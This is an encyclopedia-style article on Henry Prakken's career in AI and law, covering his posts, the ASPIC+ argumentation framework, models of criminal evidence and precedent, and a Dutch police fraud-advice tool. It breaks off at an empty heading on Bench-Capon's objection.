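# Henry Prakken: career and work in artificial intelligence and law

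## Education, posts and offices from 1985 to 2026

Henry Prakken is a Dutch scholar with degrees in law and philosophy who builds formal models of how lawyers argue. He is Professor of Artificial Intelligence and Law at Utrecht University. Researchers in AI and law model legal reasoning by computer and build AI systems for legal work, such as programs that check whether an applicant qualifies for a benefit or that set out the arguments on both sides of a dispute. Prakken also works in computational argumentation, the use of computers to study argument in any subject, and much of his research belongs to both fields.

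In his inaugural address at Utrecht, *Can Computers Argue Like a Lawyer?*, Prakken (2024) said, "I have always done knowledge-based AI, using logic." In knowledge-based AI, people write down what an expert knows, often as rules, and program an explicit way of reasoning with it, usually some form of logic. The computer then applies that reasoning to the facts of a case. In data-driven AI, the computer instead extracts statistical patterns from a large number of examples and uses them on the next case. Machine learning works this way, including large language models such as those behind ChatGPT, which learn from very large amounts of text and generate language.

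The knowledge-based approach is attractive because users can see what knowledge the machine contains and how it reasons with it. The approach proved useful early in administrative law. Dutch research from the 1980s and 1990s found at least one legal defect in more than half of the decisions on social assistance applications. Officials were making mistakes with long, complicated regulations full of conditions and calculations, a kind of complexity that computers handle well.

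The hard part of building knowledge-based AI is putting the knowledge into the program. Prakken gives the example of a law under which a late application for benefits fails unless the applicant has a reasonable excuse. A simple rule-based program cannot apply the term "reasonable excuse" directly, so the designers of one system decided that anyone up to seven days late had an excuse and anyone later did not. The program could apply that rule perfectly, but a judge decides what counts as an excuse and will often look at the circumstances. Much of what a lawyer uses to answer such a question (common sense, empathy, a sense of fairness) is very hard to write down at scale. AI researchers call this the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck, and Prakken concedes that because of it knowledge-based AI has succeeded mainly in small, specialist applications. Data-driven AI, which has dominated the field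 since about 2010, avoids the bottleneck but is opaque, because its knowledge is held in statistical relationships that even specialists often cannot interpret.

### Training and early posts

Prakken came to the subject partly by luck. In the early 1980s, as a law student at the University of Groningen, he applied for a new elective called Law and Computer. Far more students applied than it had room for, and he was one of the 25 chosen by lottery. In *Argumentatiemanagement voor Juristen* ("Argument Management for Lawyers"), Prakken (2005) recalled a class visit to the university's computing centre, where the students saw a machine the size of a bookcase. An employee predicted that every university desk would have a personal computer within ten years, but the students could not imagine what a lawyer would do with one.

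Prakken took a master's degree in law at Groningen in 1985 and another in philosophy in 1988. He received his doctorate cum laude from the law faculty of the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam in January 1993. His thesis, *Logical Tools for Modelling Legal Argument*, applied logic to the way lawyers reason with conflicting rules. His supervisors were Arend Soeteman and Guy Vandenberghe, and Anja Oskamp was co-supervisor. After Vandenberghe died, John-Jules Meyer replaced him. Prakken thanked them in 2024 as "the real ones", because ChatGPT had given different wrong names each of the six times he asked it who supervised his thesis.

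Prakken then held short appointments for five years. *Curriculum Vitae of Henry Prakken* lists a postdoctoral post from February 1993 in the computing department of Imperial College London, where he worked with Marek Sergot, whom he counts as a very important mentor of those years. In October 1993 he became a research fellow of the Royal Dutch Academy of Arts and Sciences and returned to the law faculty in Amsterdam, where he spent three years at its Computer/Law Institute. During that fellowship he also spent some months at the AI centre of the University of Georgia. He stayed in Amsterdam as a guest researcher until August 1997, then moved to the German information technology institute GMD in Bonn. In January 1998 he returned to the Vrije Universiteit as a postdoctoral researcher, this time in computer science.

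### Nineteen years in two faculties

In October 1998 Prakken joined the computer science department at Utrecht, in the group of his former supervisor Meyer. He stayed a lecturer until December 2018, when he became senior lecturer. He credits Meyer with giving him the freedom to pursue his own research when AI and law was far from fashionable.

In June 2004 he added a second post, a chair in the law faculty at Groningen. His curriculum vitae gives its title as Professor of Legal Informatics and Legal Argumentation, but at his inauguration he called the chair Law and ICT. For the next 19 years he divided his working week between the computer science department in Utrecht and the law faculty in Groningen. From May 2021 to April 2023 he was also a part-time professor in the law department of the European University Institute in Fiesole, near Florence.

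In *Henry Prakken's teaching at Utrecht University*, Prakken lists courses at Groningen on legal knowledge-based systems (2004 to 2011) and legal argumentation (2015 to 2023). At Utrecht he has taught law to computer science students and computational argumentation to master's students in AI.

AI and law was not an obvious fit for either Groningen's law faculty or Utrecht's computer science department. Floris Bex, later one of Prakken's main collaborators, became his doctoral student in Groningen in 2005. Bex (2026) recalled in *AI & Recht* that Prakken, when offering him the position, warned him that nobody at the law faculty was working on AI. When Bex moved to the Utrecht department in 2014, some colleagues there took pride in not doing AI and thought law absurdly soft.

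In his Groningen inaugural address on 27 September 2005, Prakken responded to a member of the council for the Dutch judiciary, who had told an interviewer that the courts badly needed intelligent knowledge systems but that AI had promised much here and achieved little. Prakken thought the complaint half right. Deductive systems, his term for those that apply one consistent set of if-then rules to the facts, had done very well in welfare and tax offices but could not do the work of judges and advocates. For example, the Dutch Supreme Court and the Crown had disagreed about the meaning of "waste" in environmental permit law. One went by ordinary usage, the other by whether anyone still used the material. The designer of a deductive system would have to choose one of these readings in advance.

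Exceptions cause similar trouble. In the American case *Riggs v. Palmer*, a grandson murdered his grandfather and then claimed his inheritance. Unlike lawyers, a designer who wants to keep the rules consistent has to write the exception into the main rule, so that the program checks, for every ordinary estate, whether the heir murdered the deceased.

Researchers had already built systems that could hold conflicting rules and argue for either side. Prakken thought these were far better models of legal thinking, but found them disappointing in practice because they had not reached the courts after some 25 years of research. A person still had to tell the computer beforehand what was legally relevant, such as murder.

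Prakken therefore proposed a less ambitious argument management system, which he said should support argument rather than automate it. A lawyer, judge or detective would enter the legal questions in a case, each party's claims, the arguments for and against them and the evidence for each step, with links to the documents in the file. The software would store, search, compare and visualise this information. Because users would supply the knowledge, nobody would have to fill a knowledge base in advance.

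Prakken had little evidence that lawyers wanted such software, and he presented it as modest. He had looked at Araucaria, a Scottish program for diagramming arguments, and judged it unfit for files of realistic size. Its designer, Chris Reed, then told him that about six judges in Ontario were drafting decisions with it and particularly liked its checklists of typical weak points. Prakken said that researchers still had to test whether the software helped anyone understand a case better. He announced a project between Groningen and Utrecht that would build a version for criminal investigators and test it with them. Bex was one of its doctoral students. In 2026, Bex said that their ideas had reached detectives and judges through police academy course material and new standards for giving reasons in criminal judgments, not through an AI system.

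Computers were moving from office administration into the core of legal work, arguing and deciding. In the address, Prakken also warned that if lawyers left this development to the software industry, they might end up with systems that looked attractive but were legally unsound. He therefore asked the law faculty to give the subject a permanent place in legal research and in the education of law students.

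Prakken took up the Utrecht chair in Artificial Intelligence and Law on 15 September 2023. His double appointment ended on 1 October, when he ceased to be a professor at Groningen. In Utrecht University's *Henry Prakken appointed as Professor of AI & Law*, Pınar Yolum, who chaired the appointment committee, praised his theoretical and experimental work and his success in getting models into use in law enforcement. Prakken said he wanted to see Utrecht's research in the field firmly established in the few years he had left before retirement.

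### Offices, students and the CodeX Prize

Prakken has led all three organisations that connect researchers in the two fields. The International Association for Artificial Intelligence and Law (IAAIL) is the worldwide body, and it runs the International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Law (ICAIL). JURIX, the Foundation for Legal Knowledge-Based Systems, began in the Netherlands in 1987. It brings Dutch researchers together and runs an annual international conference. COMMA is a conference series on computational models of argument that does not focus on law.

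Prakken's *Artificial Intelligence and law* gives the dates of his posts in JURIX and IAAIL. He was programme chair of JURIX in 1994, the year after his doctorate, and of ICAIL in 2001. He sat on IAAIL's executive committee from 2002 to 2007 and was its president in 2008 and 2009. He chaired JURIX from 2011 to 2015 and was president of the COMMA steering committee from 2013 to 2016. Since 2019 he has helped to organise the summer schools on AI and law at the European University Institute, and has taught at them.

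By September 2024 Prakken had supervised thirteen completed doctorates, including Bex's, and was supervising five more. At least two of those five students have since finished. Daphne Odekerken's 2025 thesis was on arguing with incomplete information. On 15 October 2025 Wijnand van Woerkom defended a thesis on reasoning from precedent; Davide Grossi and Bart Verheij were his other supervisors. Some of these students have worked at the National Police Lab AI, where researchers are attached to both the university and the Dutch police.

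In April 2023, while he was still a senior lecturer at Utrecht, Prakken shared the CodeX Prize with Giovanni Sartor, of Bologna and the European University Institute, and Trevor Bench-Capon, a retired computer scientist from Liverpool who died in May 2024. CodeX, Stanford University's centre for legal informatics, awards the prize each year for a contribution with lasting influence on computational law. According to Stanford Law School's *Third Annual Codex Prize Honors Pioneering Researchers in ‘Legal Argumentation Theory’* (2023), the three men won it for decades of joint work on the theory of legal argument. Harry Surden, who presented the award, said that this work had reshaped the understanding of legal argumentation and changed how people think about argument more broadly. Bench-Capon said that the three had been trading ideas since 1991 and that their different backgrounds and emphases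 made the exchange fruitful.

### Position in December 2026

In July 2025, in his final years as a professor, Prakken gave an invited talk at a Vienna conference on deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. The same month he lectured online on the history of AI and law for the Max Planck Institute for Comparative and International Private Law in Hamburg. The invitation to that lecture, *Event* (Schmidt, 2025), traced the field back to the 1970s, somewhat earlier than the early 1980s date Prakken had given at Utrecht. In October he co-organised a symposium in Utrecht on explainable AI and chaired its panel discussion. In November the legal historian Katharina Isabel Schmidt interviewed him and Verheij for an oral history of the field before large language models (Max Planck Institute, *Research Group News*, 2026).

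Utrecht University lists two journal articles by Prakken from March 2026 on reasoning with precedents, one written with van Woerkom, Grossi and Verheij and the other with Odekerken and Bex. He was on the committee for a workshop on legal agents, planned for June 2026 at ICAIL in Singapore.

In his September 2024 address, Prakken said he had two and a half years left until retirement, which would put his retirement around March 2027. Utrecht's staff page still listed him as a professor in its Responsible AI group in March 2026. As of December 2026, the university appears not to have announced a farewell lecture, a successor or a different retirement date.

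Bex holds a separate professorship rather than succeeding Prakken. Utrecht University's *Inaugural lecature of Prof. dr. Floris Bex* (2026) gives its subject as Innovation in Artificial Intelligence and Law and its starting date as 1 March 2025, two years before Prakken's expected departure. It belongs jointly to the science and law faculties, whereas Prakken's is in science alone. In his inaugural address, Bex called Prakken the university's first professor of AI and law and himself the second.

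## A logic for conflicting legal arguments, with Giovanni Sartor and Sanjay Modgil

When Prakken wrote his doctoral thesis, researchers in AI and law disagreed about whether logic suited their subject. Critics said it could not handle vague rules or legal practice, where two sides argue for opposite conclusions. Prakken (2006) recalled in *AI & Law, Logic and Argument Schemes* that the debate was sometimes heated.

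The critics had a point about ordinary deduction. A conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when someone adds more, but in law a new fact can defeat a claim, as the murder did in *Riggs v. Palmer*. Contradictions are a worse problem. In standard logic, two contradictory premises imply every statement, yet lawyers reason sensibly with conflicting statutes and precedents.

In his 1993 thesis, which he published in revised form as a book in 1997, Prakken answered that the critics had too narrow a view of logic. AI researchers had by then developed nonmonotonic logics, in which new information can overturn a conclusion, and logics for defeasible arguments, which support a conclusion but can lose to a stronger counterargument. He also limited his claim, describing logic in his summary in *Abstracts* as "a tool in, rather than as a model of legal argument". Lawyers also draw analogies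 and choose between readings of a statute, and logic can show what follows from each choice and where the choices conflict.

Other researchers handled contradictory information by selecting consistent subsets of it and ranking them. Prakken thought this ignored how people build arguments, and he wanted to compare arguments step by step, from intermediate conclusions to final ones. He also wanted a special "if" for legal rules, because the textbook conditional lets you infer that the condition is false when the conclusion is false. From "if the application is late, it is inadmissible" and "the application is admissible", textbook logic yields "the application was not late", but people don't argue that an application must have arrived on time because the agency had to admit it.

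### Arguing about which rule prevails

Giovanni Sartor, the legal scholar who later shared the CodeX Prize with Prakken, was working on the same problem. Prakken considered Sartor's 1992 account perhaps the best version of the consistent-subsets idea. The two published their first joint system in 1996 in *A Dialectical Model of Assessing Conflicting Arguments in Legal Reasoning*, and a more technical treatment in 1997.

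The system has two kinds of negation. One means that a statement is false, and the other means only that nobody has shown it to be true. A rule can therefore make a late application inadmissible if nobody has shown an excuse. When two arguments conflict, priorities between their rules determine which is stronger.

Earlier systems could also rank rules, but the designer had to fix the ranking beforehand. Prakken and Sartor let the parties argue about the ranking. Suppose two statutes give opposite results. One party argues that the later statute prevails, and the other that the earlier one does because a higher authority enacted it. The system treats both like arguments about the case itself, so they can conflict and lose to stronger arguments.

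Prakken and Sartor test a conclusion by having two players dispute an argument for it. The proponent puts forward the argument, the opponent attacks it, and they take turns, each attacking the other's last argument. A player who has no move left loses, and the argument passes the test only if the proponent can win however the opponent plays. For example, two witnesses, John and Bob, contradict each other about whether a suspect was at the crime scene. The proponent relies on John. The opponent answers with Bob, whose word carries more weight because he is an adult and John is a child. The proponent then replies that Bob has a strong reason to hate the suspect, so his testimony is unreliable. If the opponent has no answer, John's testimony stands again, which Prakken calls reinstatement.

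The proponent has a heavier burden than the opponent. The opponent's arguments need only be as strong as the ones they attack, while the proponent's replies must be stronger. If the arguments are equally strong, the opponent prevails, because the opponent only has to raise a doubt that the proponent cannot remove.

Prakken did not think this was an adequate model of a legal burden of proof, though it resembles one. In 2001 he pointed out that the logics of the time could not shift a burden from one party to the other, while existing models of legal procedure shifted it with every counterargument. In a 2009 chapter, he and Sartor distinguished three burdens. A party with the burden of persuasion loses the issue unless the evidence at the end of the case meets the required standard. A party with the burden of production must offer some evidence, or the judge decides the issue against that party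 without a trial. A party has the tactical burden when it is currently losing the argument and would be wise to answer. Only this last burden follows automatically from the logic, so the law has to assign the other two.

In 1998 Prakken and Sartor extended their model of legal dispute to precedents. They represented a past case as the arguments on both sides and the court's reasons for preferring one of them. A lawyer who draws an analogy with the case, or distinguishes it, introduces new information, which the other side can then attack.

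In their 2002 survey of the field, Prakken and Sartor placed much of legal argument outside logic in the narrow sense. They distinguished four layers: building an argument, comparing it with competing arguments, regulating the proceedings, and arguing persuasively. The rules and facts are fixed in the first two layers, but in the other two the parties supply them during the dispute.

In *The three faces of defeasibility in the law* (2004), they also distinguished three ways in which a lawyer may have to give up a legal conclusion that contained no mistake. In inference-based defeasibility, the kind that nonmonotonic logics capture, a further fact or rule defeats the conclusion. Process-based defeasibility comes from the proceedings, for example when a party fails to discharge a burden of proof. In theory-based defeasibility, lawyers find a better account of the law, such as a new explanation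 of a line of precedents, and abandon what followed from the old one. Prakken and Sartor argued that an account of legal reasoning needs all three.

### How ASPIC+ works

By the early 2000s there were many logics for defeasible argument, and they were hard to compare. The European project ASPIC (2004 to 2007) tried to bring the main ones together. Prakken published a generalised version of its framework, ASPIC+, in 2010, then developed it further with Sanjay Modgil, a computer scientist at King's College London. They set it out at length in a 2013 article and later published a corrected version, *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (Modgil and Prakken, 2018).

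ASPIC+ is a framework for specifying argumentation systems. Designers choose a formal language, the rules and a way of ranking arguments, and the framework defines argument, attack and defeat. Rules can be strict (written →) or defeasible (written ⇒). Anyone who accepts the conditions of a strict rule must accept its conclusion no matter what, while a defeasible rule lets them reject the conclusion if there is a good reason to.

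An argument starts from premises and applies rules to them one after another. Some premises are axioms, which nobody can attack. The rest are ordinary premises, which are open to challenge. Each intermediate stage is itself an argument, called a sub-argument. One argument can attack another in three ways:

- An undermining attack contradicts an ordinary premise.
- A rebutting attack contradicts the conclusion of a defeasible step.
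- An undercutting attack denies that a defeasible rule applies in the circumstances.

The idea of undercutting comes from the philosopher John Pollock. Someone concludes that an object is red because it looks red, but a second person points out that a red light is shining on it. The object may still be red, but its appearance is no longer a reason to think so. In *Computational Models of Legal Argument*, Bench-Capon, Atkinson and colleagues find earlier versions of rebutting and undercutting in the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's 1958 work, but no undermining, because Toulmin did not chain arguments together.

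Modgil and Prakken add two restrictions. First, only an argument's final conclusion determines what it attacks. Otherwise every extension of a counterargument would be another attacker, and in a rich enough logic there would be infinitely many. Second, a critic cannot directly attack the conclusion of a strict step, since anyone who accepts the step's conditions is committed to its conclusion. The critic must instead attack a premise or an earlier defeasible step.

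An attack is a conflict between arguments, and it counts as a defeat if it succeeds once preferences are taken into account. A rebutting or undermining attack succeeds unless the attacker is weaker than the sub-argument it targets. An undercutting attack always succeeds, because it already amounts to a preference for not drawing the inference. To decide which argument is weaker, a designer can compare only the last defeasible rules on each side (the last-link principle) or all the defeasible rules and ordinary premises (the weakest-link principle).

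ASPIC+ then uses a method that the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published in 1995, which looks only at which arguments defeat which. Dung defined several versions. The most cautious produces what he called the grounded extension, in these steps:

1. Accept every argument that nothing defeats.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument defeats.
3. Accept any further argument whose defeaters are all among the rejected ones.
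4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

The accepted arguments are justified. An argument that is neither accepted nor rejected at the end is undecided, and so not justified.

### A late application

In his 2024 address, Prakken took the example of the late benefit application a step further. Suppose a judge has already held that an applicant who was ill had a reasonable excuse, and now someone applies late because a child was ill. Three arguments are enough to show how ASPIC+ handles such a case, if both sides agree on the facts and every rule is defeasible:

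- A: The application is late ⇒ it is inadmissible.
- B: The applicant's child was ill ⇒ there was a reasonable excuse ⇒ the lateness rule does not apply.
- C: The applicant was not ill ⇒ there was no reasonable excuse.

B undercuts A. C and the first step of B, the sub-argument that there was an excuse, rebut each other. B as a whole does not attack C, because its final conclusion is about the lateness rule. The outcome therefore depends on how the two interpretations of "reasonable excuse" rank.

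Suppose B's interpretation rule ranks higher, perhaps because family life matters more here than efficient administration. C is then too weak to defeat the claim that there was an excuse, and that claim defeats C. Nothing defeats B, so B is accepted and A is not. The agency can no longer reject the application for lateness. But nobody has yet shown that the application is admissible, since B only removes a reason for rejecting it.

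If C's interpretation rule ranks higher, nothing defeats C. C defeats B at its first step, and B was the only argument that defeated A. A is therefore restored, and the application is inadmissible.

If neither rule ranks higher, C and the first step of B defeat each other. C also defeats B, and B defeats A. Each of these arguments has a defeater, so the procedure accepts only the agreed facts, and none of A, B and C is justified.

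A court has to choose an interpretation and give reasons, and those reasons are arguments too. In basic ASPIC+ the ranking of arguments comes from outside, which is a step back from what Prakken and Sartor had done in 1996. In a 2010 paper, Modgil and Prakken extended the framework so that arguments about preferences can attack the attacks between other arguments.

### Keeping the conclusions consistent

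Some early systems could end up accepting conclusions that contradicted each other. In 2007 Martin Caminada, a former doctoral student of Prakken's, and Leila Amgoud, of the computer science institute IRIT in Toulouse, proposed four tests, known as rationality postulates:

- Anyone who accepts an argument also accepts its sub-arguments.
- The accepted conclusions include everything that follows from them by strict rules.
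- No two accepted conclusions contradict each other.
- No contradiction appears when someone applies the strict rules to the accepted conclusions.

ASPIC+ meets the postulates only under certain conditions, as a small example shows. One witness puts a suspect in Utrecht at noon, and a more reliable witness puts him in Groningen at the same time. The designer has included the strict rule "in Utrecht → not in Groningen" but has forgotten the reverse, "in Groningen → not in Utrecht". The first witness's story leads to "not in Groningen", which attacks the second witness's story but is too weak to defeat it. The second story cannot attack the first, because "not in Groningen" comes from a strict rule, which protects it from attack, and nothing contradicts "in Utrecht". Both stories survive, so the system accepts both that the suspect was in Groningen and that he was not.

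The remedy is to add the reversed rule, "in Groningen → not in Utrecht". The more reliable story then leads to "not in Utrecht" and defeats the weaker one. Modgil and Prakken therefore require designers to include the reversed forms of all strict rules, or otherwise ensure that strict reasoning works in both directions. The axioms must also be consistent.

The ranking of arguments must be "reasonable". An argument that uses only axioms and strict rules must outrank any fallible one, and adding strict steps to a single argument must not make it stronger or weaker. There is a further requirement for groups of arguments: it must never happen that each member of a group outranks an argument built by strict steps from all the others. (A technical condition on one-way conflicts also applies. Prakken had stated it wrongly in 2010, and he and Modgil later repaired it.)

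### Amgoud's criticism and a later correction

Amgoud, who had worked with Prakken on the original ASPIC project, criticized its successor in *Five Weaknesses of ASPIC+* (2012). Amgoud objected, among other things, that the framework had too restricted a notion of consistency and could give undesirable results. Amgoud's slides of the same title include the example of the three statements "x", "if x then y" and "not y". These are inconsistent by ordinary logical standards, but ASPIC+ counts them as consistent because none is the direct negation of another.

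Prakken and Modgil replied the same year, in *Clarifying some misconceptions on the ASPIC+ framework*, that Amgoud had left out half of their definition. ASPIC+ also defines indirect consistency, which depends on what can be derived with the strict rules. The version they answered had no rules, so "y" could not be derived from "x" and "if x then y". They showed that if a designer includes every valid inference of classical propositional logic as a strict rule, indirect consistency is the same as classical consistency. The three statements then attack one another through their consequences, and no acceptable set contains all three.

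Amgoud also objected to the restriction on rebutting. Suppose one argument has several defeasible steps followed by a final strict one, while its rival has only strict steps until a single defeasible step at the end. In ASPIC+ the first can rebut the second, but the second cannot rebut the first, although the first is no more certain. Prakken and Modgil replied that the example lacked the reversed strict rules. Once a designer adds them, the rival can attack an earlier step of the first argument, as the more reliable witness's argument does in the Groningen example.

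They conceded that, under an obvious definition, the logic underlying ASPIC+ does not meet the standard conditions that the logician Alfred Tarski set for a consequence relation. They said they had never claimed that it did, and did not regard this as a flaw.

The reply is convincing on consistency, since Amgoud's examples do not refute the theorems. She also complains that ASPIC+ allows counter-intuitive systems, but this is a disagreement about what a framework should do. Prakken and Modgil say that a bad system built with a framework does not show a fault in the framework, because its purpose is to show which systems behave well. That is fair, but the designer must then check that a system meets the conditions.

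Modgil and Prakken had claimed in 2013 that certain ways of ranking premises and rules always produce a reasonable ranking of arguments. Sjur Dyrkolbotn sent them a real counterexample, and Dung had published a variation of it in 2016. Dyrkolbotn's example has four ordinary premises, p, q, r and s, and strict rules by which any three of them imply that the fourth is false. The premises p and q rank equally, and so do r and s, but the two pairs are not ranked against each other.

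Under one of the 2013 definitions, an argument was weaker than its rival if one of its premises ranked equal to or below every premise of the rival, and the same was not true in reverse. For example, the argument from p, q and r that s is false counted as weaker than s, because r ranks equal to s while s does not rank equal to or below p. Its attack on s therefore failed, as did the other three attacks, so all four premises were accepted together with their negations.

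Modgil and Prakken's 2018 corrigendum changed the comparison so that some premise must rank strictly below every premise of the rival, as Prakken's original 2010 paper had required. Since r only equals s in rank, the attack now succeeds. The faulty definition had allowed the kind of contradiction that the postulates are meant to exclude. Modgil and Prakken also tightened the general condition that was supposed to guarantee a reasonable ranking, and reported that the article's other results were unaffected.

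### Use of the framework

Prakken tried the 2010 version of ASPIC+ on a real judgment soon after he published it. In *Popov v. Hayashi*, an American court had to decide who owned a valuable baseball that two spectators had tried to secure. Prakken reconstructed the decision with rules, exceptions and arguments about whether a rule was valid. He treated the court's use of precedents and social values as arguments about validity. Several existing logics turned out to be special cases of ASPIC+, including Carneades, a model of argument and burden of proof that Prakken had developed with Tom Gordon and Doug Walton. The Dutch police use ASPIC+ in an online tool for fraud complaints.

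Prakken still teaches the subject at Utrecht, and his course reader, *Computational Argumentation*, dates from August 2025. He also still works with Sartor. Their 2025 work is on factual causation, the legal question of whether someone's conduct in fact caused a harm.

Others have used ASPIC+ outside the law. Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme (2026), in *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making*, apply it to machines such as home assistants, whose actions can affect several people with different interests. They start from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon's view that an action is permissible if it follows principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each argument represents one person's moral reason for or against an action, and arguments with opposite verdicts rebut each other. The number of people on each side makes no difference, because Scanlon does not allow individual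 complaints to be added up. So far they have illustrated the method with a worked example set in a home.

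## Evidence and precedent, with Floris Bex and Bart Verheij

In the example of the late benefit application, both sides agreed on the facts and disagreed about the rules. In a criminal trial the parties often disagree about the facts, and Prakken worked on that problem mainly with Floris Bex and Bart Verheij.

Bex studied AI at Utrecht before he became Prakken's doctoral student. He published his thesis on arguments, stories and criminal evidence as a book in 2011. He is now a professor at Utrecht and scientific director of the National Police Lab AI. Bex and his colleagues founded the lab in 2019 with the Dutch police, the University of Amsterdam and Delft University of Technology. It began with six doctoral students and has since had more than twenty.

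Verheij has a degree in mathematics and did his doctorate in Maastricht on the formal modelling of argument. He holds the chair of AI and argumentation at the University of Groningen, where he led a project from 2012 to 2017 on arguments, scenarios and probabilities in forensic reasoning. He has written with Prakken on criminal evidence and, more recently, on precedent.

### Stories about a crime and arguments from the evidence

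When Bex began his doctorate in 2005, the Dutch press was covering the Schiedam park murder extensively. Police and prosecutors had made serious mistakes, and the wrong person had spent more than four years in prison. Bex and his supervisors wanted to know whether logic and AI could help prevent such errors by making reasoning about evidence more structured.

Some researchers analysed evidence through arguments, asking what each item supported. Others started from whole stories about what might have happened, as detectives and judges often do. Arguments show exactly where someone can doubt a piece of evidence, but they make it easy to lose sight of the case as a whole. Stories give that overview, although a good story can be false. In 2010 Bex, Prakken, Verheij and the legal psychologist Peter van Koppen published a formal theory that combines arguments and stories. Prakken describes it as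 a basis for software that helps people make sense of complex cases.

Suppose someone finds a shopkeeper injured at the foot of the stairs. The prosecution says the suspect broke in, the shopkeeper caught him, they quarrelled and the suspect pushed him. The defence says the shopkeeper tripped, and that the suspect came in through an open door and found him there. Each story is a chain of causes and effects that would explain the injuries.

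Arguments then tie the events in each story to the evidence. For example, a neighbour testifies that she heard a quarrel, and witnesses usually report truthfully what they heard, so there was a quarrel. The defence can undercut this argument by showing that she was too far away to hear anything. If the attack succeeds, no evidence supports the quarrel and the prosecution's story has a gap. The judge compares the stories by how much of the evidence supports or contradicts each one, how many gaps each has and how plausible each is in itself.

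Van Koppen, who was also one of Bex's supervisors, called his colleagues "schema builders" because he thought their logic produced only simplified diagrams of how people reason with evidence. Bex concedes that testimony can have nuances that don't fit a simple scheme.

### Connecting arguments with probabilities

Bayesian networks treat the same problem as one of probability. A network is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain statement and the arrows show which statements directly influence which others. The modeller says how probable each statement is, given the statements that point to it. When someone enters a piece of evidence, the computer recalculates the probability of everything else. For a single hypothesis and a single piece of evidence, the calculation is:

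new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose the odds that a suspect left a trace are 1 to 100, and the laboratory result is 1,000 times more probable if he did than if he didn't. The new odds are 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%. The network therefore gives a degree of belief, which the theory of stories and arguments does not. But someone has to supply the probabilities, and while there are statistics for DNA profiles, there are usually none for how likely a frightened neighbour is to mishear a quarrel.

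In 2004 Prakken argued that logic was a worthwhile alternative to probability for legal evidence. A logic of argument captures the contest between two sides and separates evidence about the events from evidence about whether other evidence is reliable. The later projects with Verheij and the Utrecht computer scientist Silja Renooij tried to connect the two approaches so that lawyers could understand what a probabilistic network implied.

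Charlotte Vlek's method, published with Prakken, Renooij and Verheij in 2016, explains a Bayesian network through the scenarios it contains. Sjoerd Timmer's 2017 method extracts arguments from a network. It first maps what could support the conclusion of interest, then adds the evidence and builds the arguments. Remi Wieten, working with Bex, Prakken and Renooij, did the reverse and used an analyst's reasoning about evidence and causes to construct a network's diagram, though the modeller still has to find the probabilities.

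In 2020 Prakken applied the argument approach to a real murder case. In the Simonshaven case, a woman was killed on a walk in the woods, and her husband, who became the suspect, said that a stranger had attacked them. Prakken reconstructed the reasoning as arguments built from the evidence, together with attacks on those arguments. His analysis appeared in a journal issue on rational proof in criminal law, which he introduced with Bex and Anne Ruth Mackor. Other researchers analysed the same case in that issue, using Bayesian networks and scenarios.

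The analysis showed that the evidence in a whole murder case could be written out in this form. Prakken offered it as a complete example to compare with the other analyses, not as proof that arguments work better than probabilities. One reconstruction by an expert in the method also can't show that judges or detectives would make fewer mistakes using it.

Prakken has also suggested a more modest role for argument software, supporting discussion of a Bayesian analysis. One expert would build the network, and others would record their reasons for doubting an arrow or a number in it.

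### The police fraud tool

The Dutch police already use argumentation for a much simpler task. Bex's team built the Slimme Keuzehulp ("smart choice aid"), an online tool for people who think a web shop or a seller on an auction site has cheated them. Because few citizens could enter logical formulas, users describe what happened in their own words, and fairly simple language software extracts the relevant facts.

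The tool then uses ASPIC+ to build arguments for and against fraud. Some of its rules come from statutes and case law, and others from police experts. For example, non-delivery counts in favour of fraud, and a well-known quality mark on the web shop counts against it. The tool works out which argument wins and advises the person whether to file a complaint.

According to Prakken, the police receive tens of thousands of these complaints a year, and the tool saves them a lot of work. In March 2026 Bex said that it was still on the police website and helped tens of thousands of people a year. He also reported that Carlos Soares had studied police staff at work and found that the tool collects much of the information they previously had to request separately, but that they still want to form their own judgement. Neither Prakken nor Bex gives a figure for how often the advice is right, so the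 evidence for the tool is mostly that people use it and that it saves time.

This was possible because the tool covers only one kind of offence and does not have to determine whether the citizen is telling the truth. If the complaint looks serious and the citizen files it, the police investigate the facts. The tool therefore needs little of the common-sense knowledge that a judge would use to choose between the two stories about the shopkeeper.

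### How a precedent binds a new case

Daphne Odekerken, whose doctorate Prakken supervised, worked on a similar police system that uses past cases instead of rules. It builds on the result model of the American philosopher John Horty, which is simpler than the model of precedent that Prakken and Sartor published in 1998. Horty's model describes each case by its factors, features that favour one side or the other. A precedent forces the same outcome in a new case under two conditions:

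- The new case has every factor that favoured the winning side in the precedent.
- The new case has no factor for the losing side that the precedent lacked.

This is a fortiori reasoning, because the new case is at least as strong for the side that won before. Suppose an analyst judged a web shop fraudulent because it had not delivered and gave no address, even though it had a quality mark. A second shop has the same three features, and its owner also used a false name. The analyst must call this shop fraudulent too, because the only difference, the false name, strengthens the case for fraud.

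A third shop matches the first but has given the customer a partial refund. The refund favours the shop, and the analyst who decided the first case did not have to weigh it. The precedent therefore leaves the outcome open, and the analyst may still find fraud. The outcome is also open if a shop used a false name but gave an address. The model does not rank a false name as worse than a missing address, though people may think it is.

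### When a fact is still unknown

Police analysts often do not have all the facts. Odekerken (2023) noted that in the practical application some values were completely unknown and others had several possibilities. In *Precedent-based reasoning with incomplete information for human-in-the-loop decision support*, Odekerken, Bex and Prakken (2026) therefore gave each uncertain feature a set of possible values and asked whether the choice among them matters.

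Suppose nobody knows whether the shop with the false name gave a refund. If it did not, the precedent forces a finding of fraud, but if it did, the outcome is open. Odekerken, Bex and Prakken call such a case unstable. The refund is relevant because ruling it out would make the case stable, so the analyst should ask the customer about it.

Now suppose the analyst knows there was no refund but is unsure whether the quality mark is genuine. The precedent forces a finding of fraud either way, since the first shop lost even with a genuine mark. The case is therefore stable, and the analyst can stop investigating whether the mark is genuine.

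Sometimes an analyst wants to decide an unstable case without waiting, so Odekerken and her two co-authors added a test of possibility, which checks whether the analyst can assign an outcome without making the collection of precedents inconsistent. In the example, a finding of fraud would fit the precedent whether or not there had been a refund, but a finding that the shop was honest would contradict it if there had been no refund. The method also allows for uncertain facts in the precedents, and the researchers give efficient algorithms for these tasks.

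### Bench-Capon's objection

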